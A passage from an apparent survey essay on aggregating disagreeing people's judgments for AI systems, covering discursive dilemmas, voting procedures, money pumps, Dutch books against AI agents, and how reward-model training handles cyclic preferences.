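This reply defeats the claim that whatever most members believe is part of the group's evidence, but the fact that they believe it can still be part of that evidence. Even if the output is unsafe, it is true that two of the three evaluators think it is safe, and that fact makes its safety more likely. Hedden could accept this as long as he insisted that the group consider all the votes together, instead of letting the majority on each question settle it.

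Buchak and Pettit also doubted that groups could put such a theory into practice. A person who finds a contradiction in her beliefs knows she has misread her evidence somewhere and can go back over it. But when majorities conflict, every member may have reasoned well from different information, and the group can't tell from the totals which majority to overrule. Hedden answers that his theory concerns what a group ought to believe, and that which procedure comes closest is a separate and partly empirical question. A procedure that sometimes produces contradictions may even be the best available. He points out that a perfectly consistent conspiracy theorist is further from the rational ideal than a sensible person with a few conflicting beliefs.

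### The tenure committee

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compare two voting procedures by how often they give the right answer. For example, a university department should grant tenure, a permanent post, only to candidates who are good enough at both teaching and research. Its members can vote on teaching and research separately, which is the premise-based procedure, or vote once on tenure.

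The calculation rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of people judge a yes-or-no question, each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

Suppose each committee member has a 0.6 probability of judging a candidate's teaching correctly and, independently, the same probability of judging her research correctly. If the candidate is good enough at both, about 60% of a large committee will vote yes on each, so she gets tenure under the premise-based procedure. But if members vote directly on tenure, each supports her only if they judge both correctly, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. About 64% of the committee therefore votes against her.

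The table gives the results for three committee sizes. The last two columns assume that half of all candidates meet each standard, independently of the other, so a quarter deserve tenure.

| Members | Deserving candidates who get tenure: premise votes | Deserving candidates who get tenure: one vote on tenure | Correct decisions overall: premise votes | Correct decisions overall: one vote on tenure |
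|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 30% | 71% | 73% |
| 11 | 57% | 17% | 78% | 78% |
| 101 | 96% | 0.2% | 98% | 75% |

With 101 members, the single vote on tenure is right 75% of the time only because it rejects nearly everyone and three quarters of the candidates don't deserve tenure. With three members, the single vote does slightly better than the premise votes because members can correctly reject a candidate for the wrong reason. For example, a member who overlooks a candidate's weak research but wrongly faults her teaching still votes against her. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the single vote has the advantage when committees are small, members are less competent and few candidates are good enough. If the committee has to be right for the right reasons, premise votes never do worse than the single vote, because whenever a majority is right about both standards, a majority is also right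 about each.

In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) works out when such a committee will contradict itself. If the candidate meets both standards and each member's reliability is between 0.5 and about 0.707 (the square root of 0.5), the probability of a discursive dilemma approaches 1 as the committee grows. If she fails either standard, it approaches 0. With 101 members who are each right 60% of the time, the dilemma arises for about 96% of deserving candidates and hardly ever for the others. A committee that treats its votes as evidence can therefore conclude that a candidate whose case produces the dilemma probably deserves tenure. On the assumptions in the table, that probability is about 96%.

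These figures depend on evaluators making independent errors. Evaluators who follow the same guidelines or rely on the same mistaken article will tend to be wrong together, and adding more of them then moves the majority's accuracy toward a limit below certainty. Dependence between a single member's judgments has a different effect. List shows that if each member is either right about both teaching and research or wrong about both, the two procedures always agree and the dilemma never arises.

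The committee must also decide how finely to divide the question. Suppose a candidate can meet the research standard with either a book or articles, and the teaching standard with either lectures or supervision. A majority may think she falls short on each of these four counts, even though a majority also thinks she meets each standard in one way or the other. Bovens and Rabinowicz observe that in a case with this structure, premise votes on the four details deny her tenure, while premise votes on the two standards grant it.

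### When good evidence supports a contradiction

Treating votes as evidence gives a less decisive result for the three evaluators. Suppose each evaluator is right 60% of the time about safety and about helpfulness, and that before the vote the output had a 50% chance of being safe and a 50% chance of being helpful. One vote for "safe" cancels the vote against it, and the remaining vote raises the chance that the output is safe to 60%. The same is true for helpfulness. The chance that the output is both safe and helpful is 36%, so there is a 64% chance that the AI should withhold it.

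These probabilities are consistent, and they favour withholding the output. Yet each of the three majority verdicts is more likely to be true than false, so a group that believes whatever is more likely than not will believe all three and contradict itself, even though it has made no mistake with its evidence. Requiring a higher probability doesn't solve the problem in general. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, any given ticket will almost certainly lose, but they can't all lose. To guarantee consistent yes-or-no beliefs, Hedden's argument needs a kind of support that is more than high probability.

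Briggs, Cariani and colleagues, in *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*, instead propose a standard of coherence that is based on accuracy and is weaker than logical consistency. A set of answers fails this standard if some other set would never contain more errors, whatever the facts turned out to be, and would contain fewer in at least one case.

The evaluators' majority verdicts, "safe, helpful, withhold it", pass the test because no other set has as few errors or fewer in every case. They contain one error if the output has one or both qualities and two if it has neither. "Safe, helpful, give it", for example, contains no errors if the output has both qualities but two if it is safe and unhelpful.

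The same is true whenever an odd number of people with consistent views decide every question by majority. Each person's answers describe one way the facts could be. The majority's answer to each question disagrees with the fewest people, so the majority's set of answers has fewer total disagreements than any other set. No other set can be at least as accurate whatever the facts are, because it would have to be at least as close to every person's answers, and its total disagreements would then be no higher than the majority's.

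However, Briggs and colleagues also prove that more complicated versions of the dilemma can arise even under the weaker standard, when the members themselves meet only that standard. Suppose one of nine suspects, from three families of three, has committed a theft. Three detectives each suspect a different family. Each is sure that the thief belongs to the family she suspects and thinks its members equally likely to be guilty. For each of the 27 possible lists of two people from one family and two from another, the detectives say whether the thief is on it. A detective says yes when a list names two members of the family she suspects, since she then thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it includes the thief. Given her suspicions, these are the most accurate answers she can give, so they meet the weaker standard.

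Every list gets two yes votes out of three, so the group answers yes to all 27. But each suspect appears on only 12 of the lists, so the group makes 15 errors whoever the thief is. If it had answered no every time, it would have made only 12 errors.

An AI could use probabilities instead of yes-or-no beliefs, but if it averages people's probabilities, the result can depend on whether it averages before or after taking account of new evidence. In an example adapted from Hedden, one evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that a safety test will come back clean, and a 5% chance that it will come back clean and the output will be safe. Another puts these chances at 75% and 60%. If the test comes back clean, the first evaluator should think the output 20% likely to be safe and the second 80%, for an average of 50%. If the AI instead averages their opinions before the test and then takes account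 of the result, it arrives at 65%. An AI that starts from fixed assumptions and updates them on all the evidence gets the same answer whatever order it considers the evidence in.

Averages can also understate what a group knows. Suppose two people start out undecided about whether the output is safe, and each finds independent evidence that makes it 80% likely to be safe. Averaging their estimates gives 80%, but multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1, or about 94%. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) notes that most current methods look for some kind of average, and proposes a method that gives the same result as multiplying the odds when people's information is independent and they start with no leaning either way. If both people had read the same test report, 80% would be the right answer, but an AI that records only their opinions can't tell whether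 their evidence was shared or independent.

### Facts and values

Hedden concedes that his account is less plausible for preferences, because almost nobody accepts Uniqueness for them. Followers of David Hume think no ultimate goal is irrational, and most of their opponents agree people can reasonably choose different goals. If a group's reasons permit it to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it can have all three preferences without going against any of its reasons. A separate requirement of coherence would then be needed to rule out the cycle.

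Hedden offers a partial defence of Uniqueness for preferences. A person's tastes may be among her reasons, so two people who choose different ice creams may have different reasons. People also try to give grounds for their values when they argue about them, which suggests that some of these disagreements come from different evidence about what is good. But this defence helps an AI only if the reasons of a divided public, taken together, support a single ranking, and Hedden doesn't claim that they do.

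Many decisions an AI makes involve both facts and values. One evaluator might call an output unsafe because she thinks its instructions for making a poison would work. Another might know they wouldn't work but still think an AI shouldn't joke about poisoning people. A chemist could change the first evaluator's mind, but the second's objection doesn't depend on chemistry. In the town with the reservoir, an AI can measure how much water each schedule delivers and predict which crops will fail, but no measurement determines how much a farm's lost harvest should count against the needs of other residents. Hedden's argument gives the AI a way to form consistent beliefs about the water, the crops and what the residents want, but it doesn't give the town consistent priorities.

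Easwaran suggests in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* that Bayesian arguments for coherent degrees of belief apply to a group when its members share a dimension of value and can coordinate their actions to promote it. These conditions usually hold strongly for one person over time and weakly between different people, though there are exceptions in both directions. The town's residents all want the dam to hold, so they have good reason to form a coherent view of its condition, but less reason to do so on matters where they have no common aim.

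### Negotiated standards

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose aligning each AI with normative standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than with people's preferences. They argue that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. Different AIs would then follow different standards, and no single AI would have to satisfy the combined preferences of humanity.

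They argue that preferences are a poor foundation because people construct them from reasons and values, which a record of choices leaves out. They also think current training confuses whether a response meets a particular standard with whether the evaluator prefers it overall. An evaluator may enjoy a funny answer to a medical question and still judge that a good medical assistant shouldn't give it. An AI that learns only which answer the evaluator chose will wrongly infer that a good medical assistant should give the funny one.

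An agreed standard doesn't prevent the discursive dilemma, since the three evaluators already share one. But a standard, like a trustee's charter, can include instructions for these cases, such as withholding an output whenever the votes conflict.

If the parties vote on a code clause by clause, different majorities can pass clauses that contradict one another. If each party has to accept the whole text, the code will be as consistent as the parties are, but a divided public may agree only on something vague. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a broad research agenda with brief arguments, and they don't claim to have shown that such negotiations would succeed.

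### Serving people's judgment or replacing it

An AI that weighs reasons for itself will sometimes reach conclusions that none of the people it serves hold. Such a conclusion can still serve them, by answering their own question better than any of them had. In the urn example, each person thought there was a 50% chance that the object was a black cube. An AI that knew what both of them knew would be certain that it was, and each person would agree as soon as she heard the other's information.

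People may still disagree about values after everyone has shared what they know. Suppose the reservoir AI decides that protecting farm jobs matters more than sharing the water equally, and 70% of the residents still disagree after reading its reasons. The AI has then substituted its priorities for theirs, even if its ranking is consistent and well argued.

Even on factual questions, weighing reasons leaves the developer with considerable influence, because the developer chooses the AI's starting assumptions and how it weighs evidence. If nobody can say which way of weighing evidence is correct, that choice will favour some members' reasoning over others'. The AI's reliability also affects how much it should rely on people's votes. On the tenure model's assumptions, an AI that judged safety correctly 90% of the time would do better than a majority of three evaluators, which is right 65% of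 the time, but worse than a majority of 101, which is right 98% of the time. As AIs improve, the case for consulting people about facts gets weaker, but the case for asking them about their priorities doesn't depend on their being more accurate than the AI.

Publishing the AI's reasons would help people challenge its decisions. Bovens and Rabinowicz, following Pettit, note that voting on premises makes a group's reasons public, so citizens can contest a decision by questioning its premises. An AI could offer the same opportunity, provided a successful challenge can change what it does. Hedden accepts that groups may choose a procedure for its fairness and inclusiveness as well as its accuracy.

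The town could therefore have the AI estimate how each schedule would affect the farms and households, publish its calculations for residents to check, and leave the ranking of the schedules to a vote. The AI's forecasts could then be consistent even if the majorities it has to follow form a cycle.

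## Whether an AI with incoherent values can be exploited

An AI that follows a cycle of majorities can spend its voters' money and get nothing for it. Suppose the 23 voters share a fund, and their AI holds option A for them. A trader offers to replace A with C for $23, or $1 per voter. The 15 voters who prefer C to A think the change is worth more than a dollar, so the AI accepts. The trader then makes two more offers at the same price.

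| Offer | Voters in favour | The AI then holds | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for A | 15 | C | $23 |
| B for C | 13 | B | $46 |
| A for B | 12 | A | $69 |

The AI has A again, and the fund is $69 smaller. All 23 voters would rather have A and the $69. This is a money pump, and the trader can repeat it until the fund is empty.

No voter wanted all three swaps. For example, the nine who rank the options B, C, A supported the first two, and the two who rank them C, B, A supported only the first. Even if only the people who voted for a swap were charged its fee, everyone would still pay, because everyone is on the winning side at least once, as they were when the 23 voters reopened their question every year.

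Larger majorities don't prevent the problem either. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a cycle of 100 options in which 99 out of 100 standards of comparison favour each option over the one before it. If we replace the standards with voters, a trader could collect 100 fees, each with the support of 99 voters.

The pump relies on several assumptions:

- Shared fund: everyone bears the fees and minds losing the money.
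- Small fees: each swap is worth more than its fee to the voters who support it. If one of the 12 who prefer A to B thought the change was worth less than a dollar, the third vote would fail.
- No foresight: the AI considers each offer without asking what will come next.
- No memory: the AI doesn't notice that it is buying back something it gave up.
- An adversary: somebody can supply all three options and controls the order of the offers.
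- No benefit along the way: only the final option matters. If A, B and C were canteen menus that each lasted a month, the voters would have paid $69 to take turns, and some of them might think it money well spent.

### Seeing the pump coming

An AI that knew the trader's plan could refuse the first swap. The philosopher Frederic Schick made this argument in defense of people with circular preferences. Dougherty explains in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that the argument assumes someone who refuses the first offer keeps what she has.

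Rabinowicz removed that assumption by making the trader persistent. Suppose the trader announces that there will be three rounds. In each round, the trader will offer whichever option a majority prefers to the one the AI holds, even if the AI has just refused the same offer. The AI can work out what to do by reasoning backwards from the last round.

1. In the third round there are no later offers to consider, so the AI accepts whatever it is offered.
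2. If the AI holds C in the second round, accepting B will lead to A in the third, while refusing will lead to B. A majority prefers A to B, so it accepts. If it refused the first offer and still holds A, accepting C will lead to B, while refusing will lead to C. A majority prefers B to C, so it accepts in this case too.
3. In the first round, accepting will therefore lead through C and B back to A, while refusing will lead through C to B. A majority prefers A to B, so the AI accepts.

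The AI pays all three fees and ends up with A, as it predicted. The two paths in each comparison differ by only one fee, which is too little to change the vote. Everyone would prefer to keep A and pay nothing, but refusing one swap doesn't achieve that, because a majority will favour a swap in the next round.

A weak point in this reasoning is that, to predict what would follow a refusal, the AI has to assume it would choose correctly in later rounds even after a choice that its own reasoning counts as a mistake. Dougherty therefore designed a pump that requires no predictions. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and the trader offers to exchange a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B for one of A, with a fee for at least one of the exchanges. Each exchange gives the agent something it prefers, whatever it does about the other two offers. If it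 accepts all three, it ends up with one unit of each again, but less money.

Dougherty points out that the argument works only if the agent prefers C to A no matter what else it has, and if its decision about one offer doesn't influence its decisions about the others. The first condition often fails for groups. If an AI stocks a vending machine with one crate each of cola, lemonade and water, people who like cola better than lemonade may still not want a second crate of cola in place of the only lemonade. The argument also doesn't apply to options that an agent cannot hold in separate units. A town can follow only one schedule for its reservoir, so Rabinowicz's persistent trader is a greater threat to an AI that runs the reservoir.

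### Plans and memory

An AI can avoid the loss by adopting a plan at the start and keeping to it. Rabinowicz accepts that no trader can pump money out of an agent who does this, provided that some option in the cycle is worth choosing when all of them are available. He doubts that rationality requires keeping to the plan, because he thinks rationality applies to each action when the time comes, not to the whole sequence. A developer can program the AI to keep to its plans whether or not rationality requires it.

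She does have to decide which plan it should adopt. Over three rounds, the AI could accept no swaps and keep A, accept one and end with C minus one fee, accept two and end with B minus two fees, or accept all three and end with A minus three fees. Every voter prefers the first plan to the last, so the last is ruled out. The other three plans still form a majority cycle, so the voters need another method, such as a lottery or a Borda count, to choose among them.

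The AI could also remember what it has given up and refuse to pay to get it back. The trader could then collect two fees but not the third, leaving the AI with B. Eleven voters prefer B to A, and some of them may think the change worth $2. But the trader has decided the outcome, and could have left the voters with C by stopping after one swap or with A by making no offers. A company that sells B may gain much more from choosing the outcome than from the fees.

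Bar-Hillel and Margalit count agenda manipulation and the money pump among the penalties of circular choice in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* The AI can remove the trader's power over the outcome by ranking all three options together with a Borda count, which gives the same winner whatever order the options are presented in.

It may be hard to ensure that an AI remembers its past trades. If its conversations share no memory, each offer could come in a new conversation with no record that the AI once held A. Someone would then have to keep a log of its trades outside the conversations and make the AI check it before spending from the fund.

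A developer might instead hope to prevent cycles by helping the evaluators give more consistent answers. *A Behavioral Arrow Theorem* (Miller and Rachmilevitch, 2012) shows that this can create a cycle. In its example, Alice ranks three options X, Y, Z and Bob ranks them Z, X, Y. Carol has circular preferences: she prefers X to Z, Z to Y and Y to X. Majority voting on each pair still produces the ranking X, Z, Y. Carol then corrects her preferences to Y, Z, X. Majorities now prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so her correction has made the group's preferences circular. Miller and Rachmilevitch prove that any rule meeting Arrow's other conditions can produce this kind of reversal.

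### Whether being exploitable is a mistake

Bar-Hillel and Margalit defend some circular choices as perfectly reasonable. Suppose runner A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Someone betting on two-person races should back A against B, B against C, and C against A. No trader can keep taking her money by offering swaps, because if she has backed A against B, she won't pay to switch to C, who isn't running. If the trader offers to change the race as well, she will pay only until she holds the bet most likely to win. If A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 65% of the time, she stops at C against A.

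The bettor avoids exploitation because the value of backing a runner depends on the opponent. The 23 voters lack this protection, because how much a voter likes C doesn't depend on whether the alternative was A or B. Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that majority rule remains open to the usual penalties for cyclic preferences, but deny that a group must give it up for that reason. A group may have ethical grounds for deciding by majority, even if this occasionally produces cycles.

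They extend this defence to a benevolent dictator who wants to give his subjects the programme they would have chosen together. If majority rule is right for his subjects, it is also right for him when he chooses on their behalf. An AI that acts for a constituency is in much the same position. The defence may excuse the AI's cyclic preferences, but the $69 is still lost.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) draws a stricter conclusion and uses arguments of this kind to defend each axiom of expected utility theory. Rabinowicz takes a middle position. He argues that a clever trader can exploit circular preferences even when the agent has foresight, but that this alone doesn't show that the preferences are irrational. The voters have a practical reason to want protection whichever view is right, but how much they need depends on whether they would meet such a trader and how much they would lose.

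### A bookmaker and a married couple

People can also lose money together because they hold different beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a bettor finds acceptable, given her probabilities, but together guarantee her a loss. In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen described one that works against two people, in a passage that Easwaran and Reuben Stern quote.

Christensen imagines shopping with his wife. He thinks there is a 25% chance of rain, and she thinks 50%. A bookmaker offers him a bet that pays him $1 if it stays dry and loses him $3 if it rains. The bookmaker then offers her a bet that pays her $2 if it rains and loses her $2 if it stays dry. Each bet is fair by the estimate of the person who takes it.

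| | Husband | Wife | Couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −$3 | +$2 | −$1 |
| No rain | +$1 | −$2 | −$1 |

Christensen thought it obvious that spouses may disagree about the weather. He concluded that a Dutch book combining different people's bets doesn't show that anyone is irrational, and neither does one combining a single person's bets at different times.

Darrell Rowbottom replied in 2013 that a couple with joint savings would be foolish to keep making such bets when they could talk to each other. Rowbottom himself talks to his wife before he invests a significant sum of their shared money.

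Easwaran and Stern side mostly with Rowbottom but think Christensen is right about many cases. They decide each case by the two conditions above, a shared value and the ability to coordinate. If the couple are buying dinner together, he might buy picnic food because he expects sun while she buys a joint of meat because she expects rain, when they have money for only one proper meal. If they are just chatting in the car park, their disagreement about rain does no harm.

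Their political examples separate the two conditions. Paul and Mitch, congressmen from the same party, put the chance that the stock market will rise at two-thirds and one-third respectively. Paul does something that will gain the party one point in the polls if the market rises but lose the party two points if the market falls. Mitch does something that will gain one point if the market falls but lose two if it rises. The party loses a point either way, so they should have coordinated. If Paul's actions combine badly with those of Nancy, who belongs to the other party, neither has made a mistake, because Nancy doesn't want Paul's party to do well. If Paul and a donor called Sheldon work against each other because the law forbids them to coordinate, they haven't made a mistake either.

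### Who shares the loss

An AI usually meets the coordination condition more easily than a group of people does, because a system that bets for both Christensen and his wife can compare the bets before accepting either. Sometimes it can't, for example when privacy rules forbid it to use what it learned from one client while acting for another. The AI is then in a similar position to Paul and Sheldon, and can avoid only the conflicts it is allowed to detect.

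A constituency shares the value at stake if all its members would bear the loss. The 23 voters all own the fund, so a trader who drains it harms all of them. If an AI instead places the same two bets for two strangers with separate bank accounts, one bet for each, the bookmaker still makes a certain $1. A developer who adds the accounts together will find a sure loss, but neither client faces one. One of them will win, and may not care that the other lost.

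Many public decisions lie between these cases. If the reservoir AI paid a contractor to move its pumps to the households' side of the valley and then paid to move them back, all taxpayers would share the cost, so they could have a common interest in avoiding the waste even if they disagreed about who should get the water. If the large farms alone paid, other residents would have less reason to complain.

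The couple can avoid their loss without agreeing about rain. In effect, the husband sells the bookmaker a ticket that pays $4 if it rains. The bookmaker buys it for $1 and sells it to the wife for $2. If the husband sold her the ticket himself for $1.50, each of them would expect to gain 50 cents, and the household would lose nothing. An AI that acts for both could arrange this sale without changing their opinions.

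Easwaran and Stern consider a similar reply, that people who work together need only a common plan of action. They answer that nobody can plan for every offer, so the group must also agree on what ratio of gain to loss is worth accepting, and such a ratio amounts to a probability. They allow that this probability could be an institutional estimate, which people use for joint decisions while keeping their own private estimates. An AI can hold such an estimate for the people it serves. The couple could instruct it to treat the chance of rain as 40% whenever it spends their savings, even if they still disagree about how likely rain is.

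### People who differ in patience

Being fair to people who disagree can expose a planner to exploitation by a trader. In Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2012), this happens because some people are more patient than others. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit that arrives a period later. In one example, two people named Constantine and Patience have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, respectively. A planner who weighs them equally must choose between a smaller benefit and a larger one that comes a year later.

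| | 10 now | 15 in one year | 10 in one year | 15 in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Patience | 10 | 12 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Average | 10 | 9.75 | 6.5 | 6.675 |

Constantine always prefers the earlier benefit and Patience always prefers the later one. The planner prefers 10 now to 15 in one year, but prefers 15 in two years to 10 in one year. The planner's preference will reverse as time passes, although neither person's does.

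A trader can profit from the reversal by charging the AI a fee for each exchange. Suppose an AI that decides in this way holds a right to 10 units in one year. It pays a small fee to exchange this for 15 units in two years. After a year, the 10 units are available immediately and the 15 are still a year away, so the AI pays another small fee to change back. It ends up with the original 10 units minus two fees, which is worse for both Constantine and Patience than if it had never traded.

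Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem extends beyond averaging. Suppose everyone has a different discount factor, and the group's method always follows a unanimous preference. If the method is also time consistent, meaning that its comparisons don't change when the same choice moves earlier or later, it must copy one person's preferences. A voting rule that never lets one person prevail against everyone else produces intransitive results for some combinations of discount factors. Jackson and Yariv also report both time inconsistency and intransitivity in a laboratory study, where 96 people acted as planners for groups and others voted on payments over time.

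An AI can avoid being exploited by the trader if it always values benefits from the first day's point of view. After a year, it would still prefer to wait for the 15 units. But from that point of view, benefits ten years away are multiplied by 0.5^10 for Constantine and 0.8^10 for Patience, so Patience has about 99% of the influence over decisions about that year. The AI therefore no longer gives Constantine equal weight when those decisions arrive.

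### People who differ in their beliefs

People's influence over the AI also shifts over time when they expect different things to happen. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study an AI whose policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy would be better for one of the people it serves without being worse for another. Each person judges the policies by their own beliefs.

In their example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it promises the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the promise, although neither cares about the cake's colour.

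Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal AI must evaluate each person's interests using that person's own beliefs, and must multiply each person's weight by the probability they assigned to what the AI has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20, so the robot keeps its promise.

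A robot that always weighed Alice and Bob equally would be vulnerable to a money pump. Before seeing the cake, it would pay a small fee to replace an equal split with the promise, because by their own estimates the promise is worth a total of 54 and the equal split 40. After seeing a red cake, it would pay again to cancel the promise, which would now be worth a total of 30, compared with 40 for an equal split. Alice and Bob would still get half the cake each, but they would have two fees to pay.

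The shifting weights prevent this exploitation. Critch and Russell show that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it would be the best policy for a single agent who starts out unsure whether Alice's or Bob's picture of the world is correct. If a trader could cause a certain loss for both Alice and Bob, refusing those trades would be better for both, so the AI's policy would not be Pareto-optimal. This protection covers only offers the policy accounted for from the start.

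Alice and Bob may still exploit each other. If Alice can dye the cake red, or control what the robot's camera sees, she gets all of it. Critch and Russell assume that everyone knows what everyone else really believes, so their theorem does not cover someone who gains by lying about her expectations. Once Bob has lost, he also has a strong incentive to back out, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that such arrangements work only if people remain willing to honour them after the implicit bets are settled.

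### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test these arguments experimentally. In the most detailed test, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns and calculated the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from the answers. One model gave a 40% chance to one range of returns, 38.33% to the range next to it, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined, although the first two figures add up to only 78.33%. A bettor could bet on each of the smaller ranges and against the combined one, and would make about 1.1 cents for every dollar staked, whatever the market did.

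The guaranteed profit, averaged over 100 combinations of stock and date, ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. It rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. These profits measure incoherence, since nobody was trading with the models.

Andrews and Sarkar put each question to the model in a separate session, to imitate a service whose users share no context. In such a service, one model could come to resemble Christensen and his wife. If unrelated details lead it to tell one user that the chance of rain is 25% and another that it is 50%, a bookmaker can profit from the difference. Unlike the couple, the two users may share no money, but a developer who bets from a shared fund on the model's advice would be certain to lose money.

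How much an AI can lose matters as much as whether it can be exploited. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word is bound to give incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats vulnerability to a Dutch book as a yes-or-no matter, because a bettor can multiply a small certain profit by raising the stakes. That is correct if the stakes have no limit. But if an AI has a spending limit, losing 0.2 cents per dollar limits its total loss to a hundredth of what it would be at 20 cents per dollar, and a trader with costs to cover may not bother with the smaller profit.

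Tests of preferences give similar results. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Chadwick and colleagues showed that bettors and traders could exploit language models with both Dutch books and money pumps. Tak and colleagues found in 2026 that models widely violated the axioms of expected utility theory, but did so much less when they reasoned more before answering. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the chance of a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models can be coherent about the economic content of a choice and still react to features that should make no difference.

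These experiments test a model's own answers, so they don't show what would happen to an AI that had adopted a majority cycle from the people it serves. Standard training prevents this because a reward model's scores cannot form a cycle, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) confirms. A newer method, Nash learning, treats training as a game between two versions of the AI, each trying to give the response that people would prefer to the other's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this method drops the assumption that preferences are transitive and can accommodate a group's cycles. It also reports that no study had tested whether the choices of models trained this way fit any consistent ranking. The 23 voters' money pump would be most worth trying on these models.

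Andrews proposes to train models for coherence directly, by penalising them to the extent that their answers don't fit any consistent set of beliefs or preferences. The method checks answers only against one another, so it needs no human feedback, but it also cannot determine how to resolve a conflict between people. A model could avoid the penalty by ranking the 23 voters' options as B, C, A; C, A, B; or A, B, C. The first ranking overrules a majority of 12, the second a majority of 13 and the third a majority of 15, and all three protect the fund equally well.

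## Whether incoherent values make an AI unpredictable

The trader who drained the 23 voters' fund could predict every choice their AI would make, even though its preferences were circular. Conitzer and colleagues mention nearly the opposite worry, that inconsistent feedback from a broad public would make an AI erratic.

Random errors and inconsistent values can both look like erratic behaviour. An AI makes random errors when it answers the same question differently although nothing relevant has changed. It has inconsistent values when its goals conflict. A delivery robot with one destination and a loose wheel makes random errors without any conflict of values. A clerk who applies three conflicting rules, always in the same order, has inconsistent values but, like Sugden's town council, is easy to predict because he gives the same answer every time.

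### How training absorbs disagreement

Developers usually build reward models on the assumption that the difference between two responses' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring response. Developers adjust the scores to fit these predictions to the evaluators' choices as closely as possible.

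This is why, in Halpern and colleagues' idealised setting, the reward scores rank responses by Borda count. If a model predicts that C wins fewer comparisons overall than it really does, raising C's reward a little would improve the fit, so that model is not the best fit. At the best fit, each response's predicted share of wins, averaged over its possible opponents, therefore equals its actual share, which is its Borda score. The predicted share also rises with the response's reward, by the same formula for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward.

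The 23 voters show what this does to a cycle. Assume that evaluators compare every pair of responses equally often.

| Response | Actual support | Support the fitted model predicts | Average, actual and predicted | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 43% over B, 65% over A | 51% over B, 57% over A | 54% | 0.12 |
| B | 57% over C, 48% over A | 49% over C, 56% over A | 52% | 0.06 |
| A | 35% over C, 52% over B | 43% over C, 44% over B | 43% | −0.17 |

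The model matches every average but gets two of the three majorities wrong. It ranks C first, B second and A third, although majorities prefer A to B and B to C. Scores cannot form a cycle, so the reward is coherent whatever the public thinks.

Before fitting the model, many developers record only which response the majority preferred in each pair and treat the minority's votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the 23 voters' cycle, each response wins one contest, so all three get the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favour any of them, and the AI keeps whatever habits it had before. The same votes put C first or leave a three-way tie, depending on a data preparation step that few people outside the company would know about.

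### Why a coherent reward can still surprise people

The Borda count depends on which responses are on the list. Suppose the developer adds another version of B that differs only in wording. Every voter ranks the two versions next to each other, and the voters split evenly between them, which gives each version 11.5 points from that comparison.

| Extra versions of B | Points for A | Points for each version of B | Points for C | First place |
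|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 24 | 25 | C |
| 1 | 32 | 35.5 | 35 | B |
| 9 | 128 | 127.5 | 115 | A |

Any of A, B and C can come first, depending on how many extra versions are added, even though nobody has changed their mind about the three. Adding one version helps B because C does badly against that version. Adding nine helps A because A narrowly beats each of them.

This problem is likely to come up in practice. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers usually sample candidate responses from a language model, which tends to express a few answers in many ways. Developers can delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving a response less weight when many others resemble it. If the ten versions of B together count as one response, the order goes back to C, B, A. The developer still has to decide which responses count as similar,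 for example whether adding a safety warning makes an answer different.

Adding an option can change which of the existing options wins even when the public's preferences contain no cycle. For example, a rule might give an option one point for every option a person ranks below it. If three people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins by three points to two. If the developer then adds a slightly worse version of B, which everyone ranks just below the original, B wins by seven points to six. The aggregation rule causes this instability, so making the public's values coherent would not remove it.

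Training can also magnify a small difference in reward. In the idealised case, the trained AI gives a response with probability proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, the 23 voters' rewards have the following effect.

| β | C | B | A |
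|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| 10 | 62% | 35% | 3% |
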